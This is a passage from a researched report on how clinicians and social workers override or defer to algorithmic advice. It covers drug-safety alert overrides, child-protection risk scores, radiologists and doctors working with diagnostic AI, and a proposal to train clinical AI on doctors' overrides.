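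Workers talked most about scores that contradicted their decision, usually to explain why the score was wrong. Some thought the score gave too much weight to the past. One team dropped a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's earlier problems. Others thought particular facts, such as alcohol abuse, affected the score too much, and that it could not take into account that two parents had been sober for two weeks. Workers also said the score lacked context. They justified dropping four reports by pointing out that the family was already in contact with social workers or that the parents had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor.

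A developer would need to treat these reasons differently. A family that already has a social worker is like Leo's, because the score may be accurate even if another investigation would add little. The parents' recent sobriety is private information that might change the risk itself. The claim that the tool gives alcohol too much weight is a guess about the model, which a developer can test by changing that input and recalculating the score. Such guesses can be wrong. For example, workers assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but the tool did not use them.

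The workers gave these reasons after deciding, so some may have been justifications rather than the real causes. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, a score of 16 made a team reconsider cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to ask colleagues to add a new allegation of sexual abuse to an open case. Overall, the scores had no detectable relationship to the teams' decisions.

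Timing may help explain why the score seemed to matter more in Grimon and Mills's trial. Teams in that trial looked at the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, so it could influence their discussion. In Douglas County, workers had already formed a view when they saw it. Showing the score late may have made it less useful to them, but it makes their agreement with it more informative, because they had usually reached the same conclusion on their own.

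## Drug-safety alerts that doctors dismiss

Doctors dismiss most drug-safety alerts, and in most studies, experts who check the patients' charts find that most of the dismissals were reasonable. The doctors usually leave only a click or a reason picked from a menu, whereas the child-protection teams in Douglas County explained aloud why they disagreed with a score. The recorded reasons are poor evidence of what the doctors thought or did next. Doctors' angry comments have been more useful, and led one hospital network to find dozens of faulty alert rules.

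### From order to override

When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software checks the order against the patient's other medicines, allergies, age and test results, and shows an alert if it matches a rule in its database. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes such a system in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The software had about 5,000 rules on interactions, meaning pairs of drugs that can do harm together. For life-threatening pairs, the doctor had to stop one drug before going ahead. For pairs likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could cancel the order or override the alert. To override it, the doctor had to choose a reason from a menu: they would monitor the patient, would adjust the dose, knew that the patient had tolerated the combination, had no reasonable alternative, or had some other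 reason. Milder warnings appeared without interrupting the order.

The recommendation is not to prescribe the drug as ordered, and the doctor overrides it by prescribing the drug anyway. The selective labels problem applies here too, because the hospital can check whether the drug was safe only if the doctor overrides the alert.

The log can also record an alert as accepted even if the doctor then reverses the decision. The 2022 analysis *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who cancelled an order after an alert later prescribed the same drug, so it counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

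### Why the override rate is so high

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and found that doctors overrode about 80% of alerts on average, and between 55% and 96% in individual studies. An earlier review of several alert types, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), found a range of 46% to 96%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports a higher rate at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023.

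Many of the alerts are bad. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that 80% of 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals warned of a duplicate drug. A doctor who combined warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose could set off several of these alerts.

A change of software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston gives better evidence that override rates depend on the alerts themselves. The hospital had spent years removing irrelevant alerts from its own system, then replaced it with a commercial one in 2015. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright et al., 2017) found much higher rates of both alerts and overrides in the new system. The doctors are unlikely to have suddenly become careless. The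 new system also showed its alerts later, when the doctor signed the order, which may have made doctors less willing to change it.

Doctors may also know something that the rule leaves out. In Birmingham, 70% of the allergy alerts were for a drug the patient had already received, in most cases after the allergy was recorded. Only about 10% of alerts were for the exact drug listed as the allergen. The rest were for a related drug, such as codeine for someone with a recorded reaction to morphine.

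The remaining explanation is alert fatigue, which can lead doctors to dismiss important warnings along with needless ones. Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of fatigue, but Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a way to tell whether fatigue was present. They propose looking for a lasting fall in the share of alerts that doctors handle appropriately, measured from an earlier baseline. They suggest that a simpler clue is doctors dismissing all kinds of alert at similar rates, since doctors who still read the alerts should dismiss some kinds far more often than others.

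By that test, the evidence differs between hospitals. In six of the Boston hospital's intensive care units, doctors overrode 97% of alerts about kidney function but only 2% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. In Birmingham, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. The rate was 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. Many of those overrides were probably safe because of the patient's history, but the nearly identical rates suggest that the history had little influence on the decision. Masud and colleagues raise the possibility that overriding has become automatic.

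### What experts found in the charts

To judge whether an override was right, reviewers usually read the patient's chart and apply criteria agreed in advance. Nanji and colleagues did this for a sample of inpatient overrides from a 793-bed teaching hospital, in a study summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019). Doctors there overrode 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. They approved 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 26% when the alert advised substituting a drug because of the patient's age, and 2% when that advice concerned the kidneys.

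Those shares don't carry over well to other hospitals. Alsaidan and colleagues' reviewers approved 62% of overrides of existing drug-allergy alerts and 43% of overrides for newly recorded allergies. For outpatient kidney alerts, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found 29% of sampled overrides appropriate. But in the Boston intensive care units, most overridden kidney alerts were about potassium and magnesium, and reviewers considered them clinically insignificant. The labels "allergy" and "kidney" each cover quite different warnings, so they are a poor guide for a developer deciding when to trust doctors' overrides.

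A doctor can be right to override an alert that correctly followed its rule. Alsaidan and colleagues assessed separately whether each alert had followed its rule and whether the doctor should have overridden it. All 40 egg-allergy alerts they checked had followed the rule, but 38 of the overrides were appropriate.

The reviewers' verdicts depend heavily on their criteria. Slight and colleagues found 68% of 496 interaction overrides appropriate, in a sample drawn from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. They classed certain drug combinations as inappropriate in advance, including some pairs of antidepressants and migraine drugs, so a good reason for using one in a particular patient would have made little difference. But they also called an override appropriate before checking whether the doctor had taken the promised precaution. Only 214 overrides, or 43%, were both judged appropriate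 and followed by that precaution.

#### A high score for a doctor who reads nothing

The share of overrides that are appropriate depends more on the alerts than on the doctor. Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts, of which 50 warn of a real danger.

| | Overrides of needless alerts | Overrides of real warnings | Share of overrides that are appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A clicks past everything | 950 | 50 | 95% |
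| Doctor B reads every alert | 940 | 10 | 99% |

The two doctors' scores differ by 4 points, although Doctor A misses five times as many dangers. Most chart reviews look only at overrides. To tell the doctors apart, reviewers would also have to examine the alerts that each doctor accepted, then compare how often each overrode real warnings and needless ones.

#### Harm to patients

The clearest evidence linking bad overrides to harm comes from the Boston intensive care units. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 overrides from 2016 and 2017 and judged 82% of them appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know these judgments, looked for injuries among patients who received the drug after an override. They found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Masud and colleagues cite this roughly sixfold difference as a reason for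 concern about allergy alerts.

Only 4 of the 56 injuries were definitely due to the drug, and 36 were a prolonged QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical activity that can precede a dangerous rhythm. The pharmacists considered the patient's earlier QT reading when they judged whether an override was appropriate. This weakens the comparison, because patients with a high earlier reading were more likely both to have an override marked inappropriate and to have a high reading later, even if the drug had no effect.

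Even if the figures are accurate, about five in six inappropriate overrides led to no recorded injury. A developer who kept only the overrides with no recorded injury would therefore keep most of the inappropriate ones.

It is also unclear how much the alerts protect patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients, nearly all from randomized trials. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the benefit is substantial or absent.

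### Reasons picked from a menu

If the reason a doctor records for an override is true, it could help a developer tell whether the doctor knew something the system didn't or was just in a hurry. Slight and colleagues checked the reasons in their sample against what happened next. In 121 appropriate overrides, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient as recommended. Reviewers found the relevant test in only 36% of these cases within a set period, such as two weeks for digoxin, a heart drug, or 12 weeks for lithium. Doctors who promised to adjust the dose did so in 60% of 35 cases. When doctors said the patient had already tolerated the drug combination, enough time had passed to support the claim in 81% of 78 cases.

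"Will monitor" is a poor label for a safe decision, because some doctors who choose it never order the test. A missing test does not prove that the doctor lied. Some doctors probably meant to order it and forgot, and others may have chosen the option that let them continue.

Menus can also leave out the most likely reason for an override. In Birmingham, 70% of alerts were for drugs the patient had taken before, but this is not among the nine reasons that Masud and colleagues list. The most common choices were "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (43%) and "Chart Review: No action" (29%). Physicians there told the researchers that they often expected a false alarm and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default.

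The Saudi records are even less informative. Doctors selected no reason for 38% of 4.2 million overrides. For another 43%, they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that an override happened. They typed a comment in fewer than 1 in 200 cases, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

The patient's chart is often a better source of the reason for an override than what the doctor enters in the alert. Slight and colleagues found 80 overrides where the doctor had chosen "other" and explained nothing. The notes contained a possible reason for 70 of them, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. A developer with access to the charts could recover some reasons this way, though a plausible reason in the notes may not be the one the doctor acted on.

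### Angry comments and broken rules

Free-text comments were much more useful at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital network, where a student researcher happened to notice how furious some of them were. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the complaints were justified. The alerts included reminders about tests and treatment as well as drug warnings. Of 282 rules, 120 had at least 10 comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each rule and compared them with the patient's chart and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if it had fired even once when, by its own logic, it should not have.

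By that standard, 62 of the 120 rules were broken. Another 13 worked as written but ignored an important fact in the chart. These 75 rules made up more than a quarter of all the rules in use, and the true share could be higher because nobody investigated rules with few comments.

One rule warned about low potassium in patients taking digoxin. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. Fixing the rule cut the alerts from 977 a week to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the software had filed it under a different drug class. One user typed "You are stupid" in response. A third rule recommended blood tests for patients using cyclosporine, even though some used it only as eye drops.

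A model trained naively on the carvedilol overrides could learn that doctors don't want beta blockers for patients with heart disease, which is nearly the opposite of the truth. Aaron and colleagues instead treated each comment as a checkable claim about the software. They only had to check whether the patient was on carvedilol, not whether the doctor was a good judge of treatment. They fixed the rule by adding the missing drug class, which also corrected the alert for doctors who had never complained.

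The team also tested ways to find broken rules faster. Ranking rules by how often users commented was no better than chance. Ranking them by the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A trained text classifier found 17. The network chose the simpler approach of emailing staff all the previous day's comments, with the irritated ones highlighted.

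Language models may make reviewing override comments practical for hospitals that have more than staff can read. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, used one to summarize 3,919 comments on eight alerts and suggest improvements. Someone still has to check complaints against the patient's chart, because even a strongly worded complaint can be wrong.

### Silencing alerts by machine learning

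Other researchers want to use prescribers' past responses to decide which alerts to show at all. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, describes systems that learn how each prescriber responds and suppress alerts accordingly. So far, researchers have shown only that this approach is feasible at single sites.

In the Birmingham data, a model that always predicted an override would be right for 98.9% of allergy alerts, but a hospital that used it to silence alerts would silence all of them, including about 8,100 for potentially life-threatening reactions. Prescribers accepted only about 120 of those 8,100. A more selective model would have few accepted alerts from which to learn which ones are important, and doctors had dismissed most of the important ones too.

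Whether to show an alert should depend on more than the chance that a doctor will dismiss it. A hospital should silence an alert only if

chance that it prevents harm × size of the harm < cost of the interruption.

Suppose two alerts each have a 1% chance of preventing harm, and interrupting a doctor does 1 unit of harm. The first alert would prevent nausea, a harm of 10 units, so its expected benefit is only 0.1 units and the hospital should silence it. The second would prevent a fatal allergic reaction, a harm of 10,000 units, so its expected benefit is 100 units. Doctors might override both 99% of the time, so a model of their behaviour would treat the two alerts alike.

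Once the model silences an alert, doctors can no longer accept it, so the log will contain no evidence that silencing it was a mistake. To catch such mistakes, a hospital could keep showing a small random share of the alerts the model would otherwise silence and have experts review the patients' charts.

Facts about the patient are a safer basis for refining alerts than doctors' habits. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a September 2026 review, describes work that uses whether the patient has tolerated the drug before, the exact drug name and the severity of the recorded reaction. One prototype, HELIOT, also reads free-text descriptions of past reactions. It did better than conventional rules, but the test used synthetic patients. Masud and colleagues estimate that a hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts based on earlier doses, but caution that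 nobody has established how many can be suppressed without compromising safety.

Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses MedAware, a machine-learning system that flags prescriptions that are unusual for the patient. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that MedAware raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules, and that its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. If "five times more relevant" refers to the share of alerts that were relevant, MedAware raised only about a twentieth as many relevant alerts. Doctors may well have heeded more of them, but the comparison does not show how many dangers MedAware missed. In a separate study at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have raised 68% of MedAware's alerts, so the two approaches seem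 to catch partly different errors.

One of the 2,448 overrides in the Boston intensive care units involved a patient whose QT interval was 535 milliseconds on admission, above the 500 that the reviewers counted as an injury. The patient was taking the antiviral ritonavir, and quetiapine for agitation, when a doctor overrode an alert and added trazodone. The patient's heart stopped, and he or she died a few days later. The reviewers thought the override was possibly to blame. A model that learned from doctors' overrides might have silenced that alert, because doctors in those units dismissed 92% of interaction alerts. A rule that checked the patient's QT reading could have kept it, while sparing doctors the same warning for patients with normal readings.

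## Doctors who overrule or defer to diagnostic AI

Unlike a drug alert, which responds to an order the doctor has already made, diagnostic AI suggests an answer to a question the doctor is still considering, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. In the largest experiment described here, an AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its assessments did not make them more accurate on average. They gave those assessments too little weight, while doctors in other experiments followed AI advice that was wrong. Some researchers now argue that doctors tend to make an AI's diagnoses worse when they review them. Most of their evidence comes from written test cases, where the doctor has no information about the patient beyond what the AI was given.

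### Radiologists with and without an AI's opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. The study's AI was CheXpert, a research model from 2019 trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each possible finding, such as an opacity in the lung. Radiologists usually also have the patient's history, which in this study meant the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

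Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's history and some with both. In two parts of the experiment, 68 radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI, which showed how the AI's probabilities changed their assessments.

Most of these findings have no definitive test. Where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious, so the selective labels problem arises here too. The researchers therefore averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel. The panel saw the patients' histories, which made the standard harder for the AI to meet.

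The AI scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it outperformed 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own about 18% closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's unaided one scored 0.88. The radiologists' opinions were therefore worth adding to the AI's, but the radiologists did not manage to combine the two themselves.

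The average also combines benefits and harms. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when it gave a mid-range probability. It helped radiologists who had been unsure and misled those who had been correctly confident that nothing was there.

#### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a formula for how a radiologist updates an opinion:

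odds after seeing the AI = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Someone who weighed everything correctly would have d = 1 and b = 1. The estimates were 0.88 for d and only 0.26 for b.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output is eight times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. If the two opinions rest on separate evidence, the odds should rise to 8 to 4, a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises only to about 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

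The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent evidence, even though both had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of a finding at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Only 10% of patients have the finding, so the radiologist takes the AI's figure as a new reason to worry and, with the estimated weights, goes up to about 50%. But the AI was probably responding to the same shadow and gave a lower figure, so the radiologist should perhaps have lowered the estimate. The researchers estimate that this mistake pushed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and that the AI reduced accuracy in those readings.

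They conclude that a hospital would do better to assign most cases to either the AI alone or the radiologist alone. For lung opacities, if missing one is harmful enough, the best division would have a radiologist read about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's opinion.

The radiologists had seen only 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, and they might have learned to use it better with months of feedback. Even so, a developer would learn more from their unaided readings than from their final decisions with the AI, because the AI had already influenced those decisions.

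### Departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Anticoagulants, which make blood less likely to clot, prevent many of these strokes but can cause bleeding. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) examines doctors' departures from written guidelines on who should get these drugs. The guidelines served the same purpose as an algorithm's recommendations, though no AI was involved.

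Some doctors might depart from a guideline because they have never heard of it. To distinguish them from doctors who depart knowingly, the researchers searched doctors' notes for when each doctor first mentioned the guidelines. Doctors followed the guidelines more often after that, but still often departed from them.

To test whether these doctors knew better than the guidelines, Abaluck and colleagues used eight randomized trials to estimate how much different kinds of patients gain from treatment, then compared those estimates with the doctors' choices of whom to treat. The differences in benefit they could measure did not justify most departures from the guidelines. Stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes, a much larger gain than would come from telling more doctors about them.

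This is a better test than checking whether untreated patients later had strokes, because randomized trials measure how much treatment helps rather than the patient's risk (the distinction in the example of Leo and Mia). But the test can't account for facts missing from the data, such as that a patient keeps falling and might bleed badly.

Doctors' records suggest that such facts account for some departures. *Thromboprophylaxis for Patients with High-risk Atrial Fibrillation and Flutter* examined emergency patients who went home without an anticoagulant. Doctors recorded a reason in 139 of 227 cases. The most common reasons were that the patient's regular doctor should discuss the decision, that the patient might bleed, that the patient had refused, and that the heartbeat had returned to normal. Only the bleeding risk and the return to a normal heartbeat concern the medical balance of risks.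 A refusal is the patient's choice, and leaving the matter to another doctor postpones the decision.

### Following advice that is wrong

Researchers can measure automation bias in medicine most easily by planting errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

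*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar trial, in which 44 physicians with training in AI were given written cases. They scored 84.9% when a language model's advice was free of errors and 73.3% when it contained errors.

Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, rather than with no advice. Part of each drop may therefore come from losing the help of right advice rather than from being misled. The drop among inexperienced radiologists is so large that lost help is unlikely to explain all of it, but the 12-point drop in the other trial is harder to split between the two causes.

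These findings are compatible with the neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found, because doctors can give an AI too little weight overall and still accept some of its wrong advice. The form of the advice may also matter. CheXpert gave a probability, which a reader can partly accept, while the mammogram readers saw a single suggested category.

#### When outcomes contradict the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would stop trusting an AI as evidence against it built up. They analysed the answers of 223 physicians in two online experiments, which again used no real AI. Each physician saw 60 invented patients, each labelled, supposedly by an AI, as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

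Recovery rates did not depend on the labels. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group.

| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Physicians' rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
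| Working drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

By acting on the labels, physicians made the AI look right to anyone who compared recoveries by label. The treatment rates in the table imply that, with the working drug, about 65% of "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 48% of "less sensitive" ones. The difference arose only because more of the first group got the drug. The average physician also left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn what happens to such patients without the drug.

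The evidence against the AI came from cases where physicians went against its label. They gave the working drug to about 17 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, and these treated patients recovered just as often as treated patients in the other group. A developer who compared treated patients across the two groups would have found the fault, which most of the physicians missed.

The setting was artificial, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. The only medical facts the physicians had were the label and the outcome, and they were not told whether the AI had been tested. On a real ward they would have had other reasons to doubt it.

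One trial with real patients found no sign that doctors were copying an AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot called PreA assessed patients before they saw a specialist. Some doctors received its assessments and others did not, and a classifier could hardly do better than chance at telling the two groups' notes apart. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but comparing whole sets of notes could miss a few serious errors that doctors had accepted from the chatbot.

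### Doctors working with GPT-4

In a 2024 trial, OpenAI's GPT-4 working alone scored higher than physicians who had access to it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

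One possible explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to question the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to compare its analysis with the doctor's, point out where they disagreed and criticize both analyses. They tested it on the same cases with 70 other physicians. Some saw the AI's analysis first. The rest wrote down their own answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them.

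| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 90%, the figure given in the trial's summary. That score is based on only 30 answers and is not statistically distinguishable from the scores of the physicians who used GPT-4. The instructions seem to have helped, since these physicians gained far more than those in the earlier trial, though they had also used AI more beforehand. Among the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

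The trial also showed a problem with treating the AI's agreement as confirmation of a physician's diagnosis. When physicians answered first, they pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen the physician's answers. Physicians who accepted the AI's diagnosis may therefore sometimes have been accepting one it had taken from their own answers.

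### Whether a doctor's review lowers accuracy

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026, the health policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argue that AI alone is likely to do better than doctors, with or without AI, at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests. They base this partly on the trial by Goh and colleagues. If so, having people correct the AI would tend to make its results worse.

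Emanuel and his co-authors rely partly on an analysis of 106 experiments, summarized in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Adding an AI improved results where people had been better than the model and worsened them where the model had been better. They also cite OpenAI's o3, which ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases. Internists who tried some of the same cases ranked it first 15.9% of the time. In 159 simulated consultations, Google's AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care doctors.

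The argument has a simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose there are two possible answers, so that overriding a wrong one always gives the right one. Let A be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that a doctor overrides and f the share of its right answers that the doctor overrides. Review improves accuracy only if

(1 − A) × c > A × f.

Take a doctor who overrides half of the AI's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, over 1,000 cases.

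| AI's accuracy | Errors the doctor corrects | Right answers the doctor spoils | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 70 | 78% |
| 95% | 25 | 95 | 88% |

The doctor is equally discerning in both rows, but most overrides are right with the weaker AI and wrong with the stronger one. Overrides become more likely to be wrong than right once the AI's accuracy exceeds about 83%. GPT-4 and o3 now have stronger successors, so the second row is more relevant than it was when these studies took place.

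The main question is whether c and f stay the same as the AI improves. Doctors who come to trust a better AI may override fewer of its right answers. Its remaining errors may also be of a different kind. A doctor at the bedside could catch a large share of the errors that come from facts the AI was never given, but will catch few of those that come from diseases that are hard for anyone to recognize.

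#### The case for the doctor

Tests that use written cases can't show whether a doctor's private information justifies overriding the AI, because the doctor and the AI receive the same facts. Someone has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which results matter. Agarwal and colleagues varied the information radiologists received and found that patient history made them more accurate. An AI could also read that history if the hospital's records contain it, but it couldn't read a patient's hesitation before answering a question.

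*Beyond autonomy*, an article in favour of AI as a teammate, notes that AMIE worked only in text, with unlimited time and no real patients. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, adds that better performance on individual tasks may not make patients healthier. In a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, a language model improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested AI as support for clinicians, so it provides little evidence of how AI would perform alone. Its results are still a good reason to measure patients' health as well as rubric scores.

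Doctors also have aims other than a correct diagnosis. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says medicine is about "the delivery of health care to people", and the association lists human connection among doctors' roles. A doctor may agree that a scan would probably find a tumour and still not order it for a dying patient who wants no more tests. This decision would count as an error under a rubric that rewards choosing the right next test.

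Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where they think people and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives that exception little support, at least for the two findings in their main analysis, since CheXpert beat most of the radiologists and did not help them on average. One of the four *JAMA* authors is chief executive of an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

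The evidence from written cases favours the *JAMA* argument, since doctors who depart from a strong model's answer on those cases probably lower accuracy on average. Nobody has yet shown whether doctors seeing patients in a clinic catch more errors than they introduce.

### Too little time to supervise

A doctor may also be able to catch an AI's errors but not have the time, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026). In their example, a specialist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. To override it, the specialist has to write a justification, reassure the patient and risk a lawsuit if the tool turns out to be right.

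This works like the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of judges, and it can lead the specialist to accept a flag they think is wrong. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that regulators make doctors the final guarantors of an AI's safety when doctors are already at the limits of their time and attention. They agree with Emanuel and his co-authors that a doctor's review is an unreliable safeguard, but they complain that it moves responsibility from the developer to the doctor.

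According to a commentary summarized in Duke Health's *Comment*, doctors can oversee AI meaningfully only if they know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. The experiments with radiologists and GPT-4 met most of these conditions, since participants had no patients waiting and could not be sued. Doctors in a busy hospital are therefore likely to override AI less often, and to accept its output with less thought, than participants in those studies.

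### Reading an acceptance and an override

A doctor's acceptance of an AI's diagnosis is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. Doctors have accepted planted errors and labels that had no basis, and the thyroid specialist has reasons to accept a flag that he or she doubts. Agreement is much better evidence if the doctor recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and the AI had not seen the doctor's, though both may still have made the same mistake about the same image.

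Overriding the AI is better evidence that a doctor disagreed with it than deferring is that the doctor agreed, because overriding takes effort and carries some risk. An override may also reflect a patient's refusal, however. Whether the doctor was right depends on how accurate the AI is in similar cases and on what the doctor knew. An override deserves more attention when the AI was unsure or had not seen the relevant facts. When an accurate AI was confident and had the same written case as the doctor, the mistake is more likely to be the doctor's.

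Even correct overrides can create an imitation gap. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a cloudy patch on an X-ray is more likely to be cancer if the patient has no cough. If a radiologist reads about a cough and rightly changes the AI's "possible cancer" to "pneumonia", an image-only model trained on that correction will learn to rate similar patches as less likely to be cancer, even in patients without a cough.

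## A proposal to train clinical AI on doctors' overrides

Singh and colleagues proposed in April 2026 that a system learning from doctors' overrides should give more weight to those from clinicians with the relevant skill. Otherwise, they argue, it will stop recommending treatments that are right for patients but that many clinicians don't feel able to start. The danger is real, but the system would estimate clinicians' skill largely from how well it can predict their choices, so a skilled clinician who often has good reason to disagree with it may look incompetent. Patients' outcomes could reveal these mistakes, but only if developers can work out what each decision caused.

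Singh and colleagues work for Altitude, which is building such a system. The company had raised $5.4 million by October 2025 for AI meant to improve the skills of nurse practitioners, according to STAT News' *As more nurses deliver primary care, an AI startup wants to guide* (2025). The proposal grew out of Altitude's work in clinics, but it is a design with no results yet. Singh and colleagues write that they are validating it and will report the results separately.

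### What the system would record

In the proposal's main example, a 67-year-old with heart failure sees a primary care clinician. Guidelines recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of a hospital stay for heart failure by about 26%. The system recommends starting it, but the clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead, which delays the treatment.

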